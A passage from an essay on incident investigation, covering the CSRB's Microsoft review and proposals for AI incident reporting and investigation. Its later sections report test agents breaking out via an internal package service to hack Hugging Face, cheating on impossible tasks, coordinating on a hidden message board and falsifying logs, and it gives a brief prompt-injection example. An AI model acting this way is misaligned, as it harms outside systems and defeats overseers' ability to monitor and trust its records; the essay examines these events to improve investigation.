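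Shostack criticised the post that month in *Comparing Retrospectives*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog. He compared the post, which was 748 words long and had no named author, with a 362-page engineering report on the collapse of the Arecibo radio telescope. Microsoft had attributed the key's presence in the file to a "race condition", an error that depends on the timing of two processes, and Shostack asked which processes these were. He also objected that the company had not kept logs long enough to show the theft, and asked it to release its full internal report. He did not dispute the crash dump theory, and as an outsider he had no way to test it.

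In November 2023, Microsoft told the board that the post was inaccurate and that the company had realised this soon after publication. It had never found a crash dump containing the key. Microsoft considered the errors "not material" and had not decided whether to correct them. When the board followed up in writing, Microsoft answered that explaining how it was considering an update would disclose privileged legal advice. The board kept asking. On 5 March 2024, Microsoft said it would update the post soon. It did so a week later, more than six months after publishing the original and eight days before the date on the board's review.

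For those six months, customers had reason to think that Microsoft knew how the key had leaked and had fixed the weakness. The correction is the board's clearest achievement, because an outside analyst could only have pointed out that the post gave little evidence.

Shostack wrote about the review on 15 April 2024 and later added *Other comments on the CSRB Microsoft Report*, where he passed on Wheeler's observation that it wasn't clear what creating Big Yellow Taxi had involved, or whether other agencies could use it. He also wanted to know how many such rules the State Department had and how often each raised a false alarm. Would catching one intrusion like this be worth ten hour-long investigations, or a hundred, or a thousand? The review mentions that Big Yellow Taxi had raised false alarms before but doesn't give the rate, which another organisation would need to decide whether to copy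 it.

### Is a verdict on culture blameless?

The board concluded that Microsoft's security culture "was inadequate and requires an overhaul", and gave seven reasons. Four were security failures before and during the intrusion: Microsoft made a series of avoidable errors, did not notice the theft of the key, lacked controls that other providers had, and did not detect that a laptop from a newly acquired company was compromised before letting it onto the network in 2021. The fifth was the uncorrected blog post. The sixth was a separate intrusion by a different country's hackers, which was outside the scope of the review. The seventh was that so many people depend on Microsoft that it must meet the highest standards.

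The NTSB's rules describe its investigations as fact-finding with "no adverse parties", and it does not assign fault. Wheeler and Shostack had urged the CSRB to establish the same norm. The Microsoft review falls short of it, since the last three grounds support a judgement on the company but do not explain how Storm-0558 got in.

But a blameless investigation can still criticise an organisation's decisions. After the 2025 collision near Washington, the NTSB severely criticised the FAA's decisions. The CSRB did not name the engineer whose account the attackers had used, and it criticised management, whose decisions had left the key valid.

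A more serious problem is that blaming "culture", like blaming "human error", can end an inquiry too early. The board explained that Microsoft stopped replacing keys because of an outage, which is understandable. It did not explain why the company then left the automated system unfinished, or whether anyone had weighed the risk of another outage against that of a stolen key. Saying that the company gave security a low priority describes that pattern but doesn't explain it. The board also depended on voluntary cooperation, and the next company might have been less willing to cooperate after reading what happened to Microsoft.

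### The critics and the case that it worked

Schneier and Wheeler thought the Microsoft review was much better than the first two but still saw serious weaknesses in the board. Microsoft had cooperated, but outsiders could not tell what it had held back, and the next company might refuse. In her *Written Testimony for The Cyber Safety Review Board*, Wheeler had already told the Senate in January 2024 that the board did not yet have the power it needed.

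According to Schneier and Wheeler, the board lacked subpoena power partly because people feared that its members would use it against competitors. Google competes with Microsoft in cloud computing, and Dmitri Alperovitch, co-founder of the security firm CrowdStrike, signed the Microsoft review as deputy chair instead of Google's Adkins. Members with conflicts of interest could recuse themselves, but Greene said that they had to do so often, and each recusal deprived the board of some expertise. Hamin and Han suggested a hybrid membership, to make the board more independent while keeping the insight of people who currently work in the field.

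Schneier and Wheeler also accused the board of failing to draw general lessons. The board criticised Microsoft for keeping a key for seven years when the company's own standard was four, but did not say how often anyone should replace one. They wanted it to point out that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes federal security standards, had no standard for this. The complaint is fair about keys. But the board did draw a general lesson when it recommended that all cloud providers include basic security logs at no extra charge, which would have helped the Commerce Department.

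Shostack disagreed with people who wanted to make the board's advice harder to ignore. After the January 2024 hearing, he argued in *CSRB Senate Hearing*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, that the NTSB benefits from being unable to enforce its recommendations, because it can propose something expensive or imperfect and leave regulators to work out what to do. Hamin and Han wanted Congress to make agencies respond to the CSRB, which fits his view as long as agencies can still reject its recommendations. He also agreed with Wheeler that the board did not need classified information. The attackers already know how they got in, so secrecy about their methods mostly keeps other defenders from finding out.

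Greene made the strongest claim for the board's success. After the Microsoft review, the company's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told all staff in a memo to "Do Security" whenever security conflicted with another priority. Greene was hardly a neutral judge, since he had helped create the board and had advised its chair during the review, but the memo was public.

It is harder to say how much of the change the board caused. Microsoft had announced its Secure Future Initiative in the autumn of 2023, before the board finished its review. TechTarget reported in *Infosec professionals praise CSRB report on Microsoft breach* that the consultant John Bambenek suspected the company had an idea of what was coming, and wondered whether the commitment would last until 2026. Much of the praise in that article came from executives at security companies, some of which compete with Microsoft. In his *Secure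 by Design roundup* (2024), Shostack described Microsoft's design plans as a "thin subset" of what CISA meant by secure design. The plans concentrated on protecting identities and isolating systems, while CISA was also pressing for programming languages that prevent memory errors such as buffer overflows.

### Older incidents

In 2023, Wheeler and Shostack had proposed that the board investigate incidents a few years old, to get around several of its handicaps. By then lawsuits have ended, most non-disclosure agreements have expired, and companies worry less about their share price, but many of the people involved still remember what happened. The board could build its skills and reputation on such cases while Congress considered its powers.

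They suggested three incidents. In 2015 Chinese hackers stole the security clearance forms of 21.5 million people from the Office of Personnel Management, and eight years later accounts still conflicted over who had discovered the breach. In 2016 Uber covered up a data breach, and its security chief was later convicted for the cover-up. But a trial is meant to establish guilt, not to explain how the company's controls failed. The third was the 2017 breach at Equifax, which they expected to be the least sensitive because the government had no part in causing it.

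Greene, by contrast, later wrote that the board was not created "to uncover truth for truth's sake" and should take a case only if the result would improve security. Wheeler and Shostack would reply that an authoritative history does improve security, just as NTSB reports on old crashes still help researchers. Greene admitted that the support staff needed work between major incidents, and suggested that they track recommendations and study trends, as the NTSB's staff do. They could also have worked on older cases.

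### Dismissal and proposals for reform

Immediately after President Trump's inauguration in January 2025, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed everyone on its advisory committees, including the CSRB. In a memo, the acting secretary gave the reason as "eliminating the misuse of resources", according to SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board*. Congress had never established the board in law, so the department could stop its work with a memo.

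The board had been investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese group that had broken into American telephone companies. One dismissed member told Axios that the review was at an early stage (*Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench*). Katie Moussouris, who had left the board the previous spring, said that any successors would probably have to start again, because the interview notes would mean little to people who had not attended the interviews.

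In May four Democratic senators asked Kristi Noem, then secretary of homeland security, to reappoint the board quickly with qualified leaders. They wanted an explanation of how each Salt Typhoon intrusion had succeeded, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Call on DHS to Prioritize Cybersecurity* (2025). Their letter also credited the board with work on SolarWinds, although the board had never reviewed that case.

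The administration had still appointed nobody by September 2025, when Greene published his proposals. But it had kept the executive order while repealing others on cybersecurity, which he took as a sign that the board might return. He wanted the board to have clearer rules for choosing cases and the ability to add temporary voting members with relevant expertise. He also proposed a limited power to compel cooperation, perhaps with approval from officials outside the board, and expected that companies would seldom resist once the board had this power. He thought the board should wait until responders had contained an intrusion, to avoid distracting them.

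Greene considered the board's closeness to CISA perhaps the biggest mistake in its design. During the response to Salt Typhoon in late 2024, companies feared that whatever they told CISA would go straight to the board. He spent months assuring them that it wouldn't, and was astonished that they were more comfortable talking to agencies that conduct criminal investigations and gather intelligence. Aviation had avoided a similar problem in 1976 by having NASA, rather than the FAA, collect pilots' reports. Greene suggested moving the board's staff out of CISA, perhaps to the Office of the National Cyber Director in the White House, and amending the board's charter so that it would have no special access to what other agencies learn while helping victims.

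## AI incidents: what the proposals take from aviation and cybersecurity

Shostack does not appear to have proposed an investigation board for AI. On his page about learning lessons, he lists AI incident databases beside cybersecurity ones, and remarks that the best databases are explicit about what they track and who their intended users are. He has also written about a July 2026 incident in which AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts other people's models and datasets.

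In *Lessons from the OpenAI/HuggingFace AI Security Incident*, Shostack thought OpenAI ran so many tests at once that nobody could examine what the models were doing, so staff apparently relied on the scores. He also objected to saying that the model had "escaped", since it stayed on OpenAI's servers and ran commands elsewhere. A news story said an agent had left notes for "future versions of itself", but Shostack thought they could just as easily have been reminders to cope with a limited memory. He argued that treating a model as a person distracts people from analysing what they see. That is good advice for an investigator, but he did not say who should investigate. Others have applied aviation's institutions to AI.

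### What public databases can teach

The AI Incident Database, which is on Shostack's list, is modeled on aviation. McGregor (2026) recalled in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that he began work on it in 2018 because companies were repeating the same mistakes and had no shared record of them. The public submits reports, and editors decide which to accept.

A record like this can show that a kind of harm keeps happening. The *Guardian* used the database's analysis to report that deepfake fraud had reached an industrial scale. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) drew lessons from recorded incidents and argued that current ways of preventing harm may be falling short. Hoffmann also noted a surge in incidents, though, as in aviation, a higher count may partly reflect more reporting.

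AI incident databases seldom show why a system failed. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan pointed out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) that these databases rely largely on public information and usually lack sensitive evidence, such as an agent's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works). The OECD runs a monitor that finds incidents by searching the news. Its entry on the July break-in, *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026), is an AI-generated summary of a press article, so it can't add to what the article reported about the causes.

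In slides for a May 2026 workshop at NIST, the federal standards institute, the database's presenters preferred "incidents" to "accidents" and "failures" because those words leave out intentional harm. They rejected "hazards" because a hazard isn't an event, and "crashes" because it is too specific. People still disagree about whether near misses count as incidents. The OECD reserves "incident" for events that lead to harm, and calls an event that could plausibly lead to an incident a "hazard".

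McGregor had expected companies and governments to contribute records, but eight years later they mostly hadn't. He blamed the law, because a company that writes down how its product hurt somebody is producing evidence for a lawsuit, and courts have begun to treat software as a product that can be defective. Governments are used to collecting data about security flaws, but collecting data about harms is politically harder because it would add to the liabilities of powerful companies. So he advised governments to start with AI security incidents, and he advised companies to have their lawyers translate incidents into engineering requirements without increasing liability.

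The advice to companies carries a risk, because Schwarcz and colleagues found that lawyers in charge of breach investigations often keep the findings from being written down. An engineering requirement may make one company's product safer, but other companies learn nothing from it without an account of what led to it.

### Two designs

In 2023 Kris Shrishak proposed a voluntary system for reporting AI near misses, modelled on aviation's. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes combining several kinds of reporting and adding an investigative board.

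In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) compared reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Their framework has seven dimensions and sets out the choices that anyone building such a system has to make.

| Dimension | Options |
|---|---|
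| Policy goal | Learning about safety, or accountability for harm |
| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, third parties, companies, employees, governments |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security |
| How far the risk had developed | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory |
| Anonymity of reporters | Open, confidential or anonymous |
| Action after a report | Sharing information, disclosure, audit or regulatory action |

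A hazard, in their terms, is a condition of the system itself, such as a flaw in a model. It becomes a "situation" once the system meets outside conditions in which the flaw could matter.

The policy goal limits the other choices. Wei and Heim found that few systems pursue both learning and accountability, because companies are reluctant to volunteer reports to an agency that may fine them. They suggested that AI might need separate systems, perhaps a voluntary one for learning and another through which citizens' reports could lead to regulatory audits. In 2021, Knake and colleagues had reached much the same conclusion about investigations.

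Wei and Heim also saw advantages in collecting reports from many kinds of people. The FAA runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of aviation workers. One study estimated that the agency hears of 91 percent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most of those reports come through one system, but at least ten others contribute, and air traffic staff often add details about collisions that others have already reported. Knowledge of an AI incident may be just as scattered among the company that trained the model, the company that built a product on it and the person using the product.

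A report still has to reach somebody who can work out what went wrong. Ezell and colleagues designed a method for this, for incidents involving AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by using tools such as web browsers. They sorted causes into three classes:

- System factors are the training data and feedback, the training methods, the developer's standing instructions to the model, and the "scaffolding", meaning the code that connects the model to its tools.
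- Contextual factors are the task, the tools available and the information the agent comes across.
- Cognitive errors are mistakes in observing, understanding, deciding or acting.

Suppose a web page contains hidden instructions, and an agent obeys them and sends a user's private data to a stranger. The malicious page is a contextual factor, and the lack of a filter for such text is a system factor. The agent's mistaking the page's text for an order is a cognitive error, but Ezell and colleagues treat such errors as results of the other factors. Investigators using their method would therefore look beyond the model's mistake, whereas security inquiries often stop at "human error".

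To test such explanations, an investigator needs logs of what the agent did, information about its tools, documentation of the system, and access to the system itself. Ezell and colleagues recommended that developers, and the companies that deploy agents, keep this evidence and give it to investigators on request.

Even complete evidence may not establish what caused an AI incident. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company had all its own records but could say only that several changes, which had looked beneficial separately, may have caused the problem in combination. Air crash investigations also identify lists of contributing factors, though usually with more certainty.

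### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 both require companies to report some incidents to the authorities. These duties cover only the most serious cases, as McGregor noted in June 2026, and nobody had yet built the means to collect, analyse and distribute such reports at scale. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in Congress that month, would define the many competing terms and lay out a path to federal reporting, starting with voluntary reports.

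Neither law sets up a body that must investigate incidents independently and publish what it finds. In *Autonomous hacks show gap in US frontier AI risk response*, Whitford (2026) pointed to the further problem of how the United States should deal with serious incidents in testing and training that pose no imminent risk of catastrophe. The break-in at Hugging Face was one such incident.

### The July 2026 incident

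OpenAI was using a set of tests called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. It ran the models as agents in a sealed-off environment, with some safeguards switched off so that the results would show the models' full abilities. The agents could get software packages from a service inside OpenAI, and they exploited flaws in that service to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, some of them broke into Hugging Face, using flaws in its systems and login credentials that other people had exposed online.

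Hugging Face was the first to notice the break-in, through its own AI-assisted monitoring. On 16 July, it announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that the intruder was an autonomous AI agent, but it did not know whose agent it was.

OpenAI discovered its role in the Hugging Face break-in while investigating something else. According to its technical report, an alert on 19 July concerned agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company found that this activity had played no part in the break-in. The next day, staff following up the alert found Hugging Face credentials in an outside account that the agents had used for storage. Hugging Face confirmed that its attacker had taken the same credentials. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on 21 July, eight days after the attack ended.

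OpenAI had earlier warnings. In May, agents in training had begun leaving one another messages on the package service, and one of the company's teams saw some of this. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run where agents were using the service in the same way, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. On 5 July, after the service had crashed, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, blocked the flaws they knew about and let the tests resume on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board. Agents started a new one on 8 July.

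#### METR's review

METR is a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems. In late July it called for independent investigations into the root causes of serious incidents, and it had already documented 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. OpenAI then agreed to let two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examine the July attack.

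Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reported that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI had explained the attack in July by saying that the models were after the answers to the test, but the reviewers concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the scoring worked.

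Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of unintended faults in the test, and were looking for a way to cheat. They had already worked out the codes that would count as a pass, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. Hundreds of agents therefore attacked another company to get around this check, which, as far as the reviewers could tell, OpenAI had not set up. Shostack's suggestion that an agent's notes might be reminders to itself cannot explain the message board, because the agents addressed one another by name. His complaint about volume is better supported, since the reviewers could not read everything either.

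Their access was generous in some respects and fell well short of what METR had asked for in others.

| What METR thinks investigators need | What the reviewers had |
|---|---|
| Ability to run all the models involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the unreleased research model behind most of the activity |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, with a bit over 90 percent of the agents' message-board activity |
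| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| Ability to search the training data | Outside the agreed scope |

They spent six days at OpenAI's offices instead of the planned two because the company invited them back twice to answer questions and fill gaps in the data. They expanded and revised their report both times.

The agreement limited the reviewers to seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what the agents did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself had contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question. The reviewers could not assess the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's infrastructure, how the behaviour had arisen, how well the safeguards worked, or OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes.

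#### How independent was it?

The reviewers took no payment, though they used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could redact anything non-public, apart from the general scope and terms of the review. It allowed them only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The reviewers said the redactions had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise.

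Unlike NTSB investigators, who don't need an invitation, METR depends on good relations with AI companies. The reviewers said they worried that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. This affected some of their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction, although they stood by their findings.

Nobody could compel OpenAI to hand over evidence for the review. Greg Casar (2026), a member of Congress, had asked the company for its logs and complained in a second letter that it had not released them. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley sent 16 questions, due by 1 October, and planned a subcommittee investigation.

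The review was thorough on its seven questions. Other AI companies might learn most from knowing why OpenAI let the tests continue after the alerts in June and July, but the reviewers had no authority to answer that question. OpenAI described those decisions in its own report, which the reviewers did not see before publication and did not check. The CSRB also relied on voluntary cooperation, but it could criticize Microsoft's response as well as establish how the intruders behaved.

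Several commentators objected to the short visit and narrow scope, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, said the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a crash investigation in this way. Fortune itself called for a regulator with the power to investigate and compel evidence.

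Publication was the strongest part. OpenAI's 37-page report and the reviewers' 91-page report came out on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI published even though outside lawyers had taken part in its response, but nothing requires it or any other developer to publish next time.

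### Where the analogy holds, and where it weakens

Aviation's practice of listing contributing factors suits this case well. The factors include impossible tasks, models trained to persist, the agents' mistaken belief about the scoring, unknown flaws in the package service, safeguards switched off for the test, and staff who let the tests continue. The three classes that Ezell and colleagues proposed have no obvious place for the staff's decisions, although the aviation scheme that inspired those classes covers such decisions in its separate levels for supervision and for the organisation.

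Near-miss reporting would be useful too. What responders found on 5 July was close to a near miss, because safeguards had failed and the company believed it had contained the problem. Wijk and colleagues noted that agents from other companies have also set up improvised message boards. A developer that had heard about OpenAI's message board in May could have checked whether its own agents had set one up.

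The comparison with aviation is weaker when an investigation concerns the model itself. An aircraft type may fly for decades, so a fix made after one crash protects many later flights. OpenAI had shut down the research model and its relatives before the end of July, and what investigators learned about that model may not apply to its successors. Lessons about shared credentials or alerts that nobody acted on should last longer.

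Investigators may also be unable to reproduce what happened. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model, and said that even its own researchers could no longer use it. That was a sensible precaution, but it prevented outside investigators from rerunning the model under slightly different conditions to see which factors mattered. Even with access, they would have had to recreate the interactions of hundreds of agents.

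A plane crash usually leaves wreckage that investigators can reach without the manufacturer's permission. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack but could not tell which model was behind it. Most of the evidence was at OpenAI, and some of the agents had tried to falsify it. In roughly 7 percent of the transcripts, they had made the record show a different command from the one they ran. The cases the reviewers found were small experiments, but the reviewers could not rule out that an agent had altered its logs without leaving a trace.

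There was also far too much for the reviewers to read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes that they did not catch for some time, and it often described events from the agents' point of view. They did not catch it lying but were not confident that they would have. The commercial models that Hugging Face tried first refused to process the attack data, so it ran a freely downloadable one on its own machines. An AI investigation board would also need to run such models on its own machines, using ones that do not come from the company under investigation. It would also need developers to keep their logs where the agents cannot change them.
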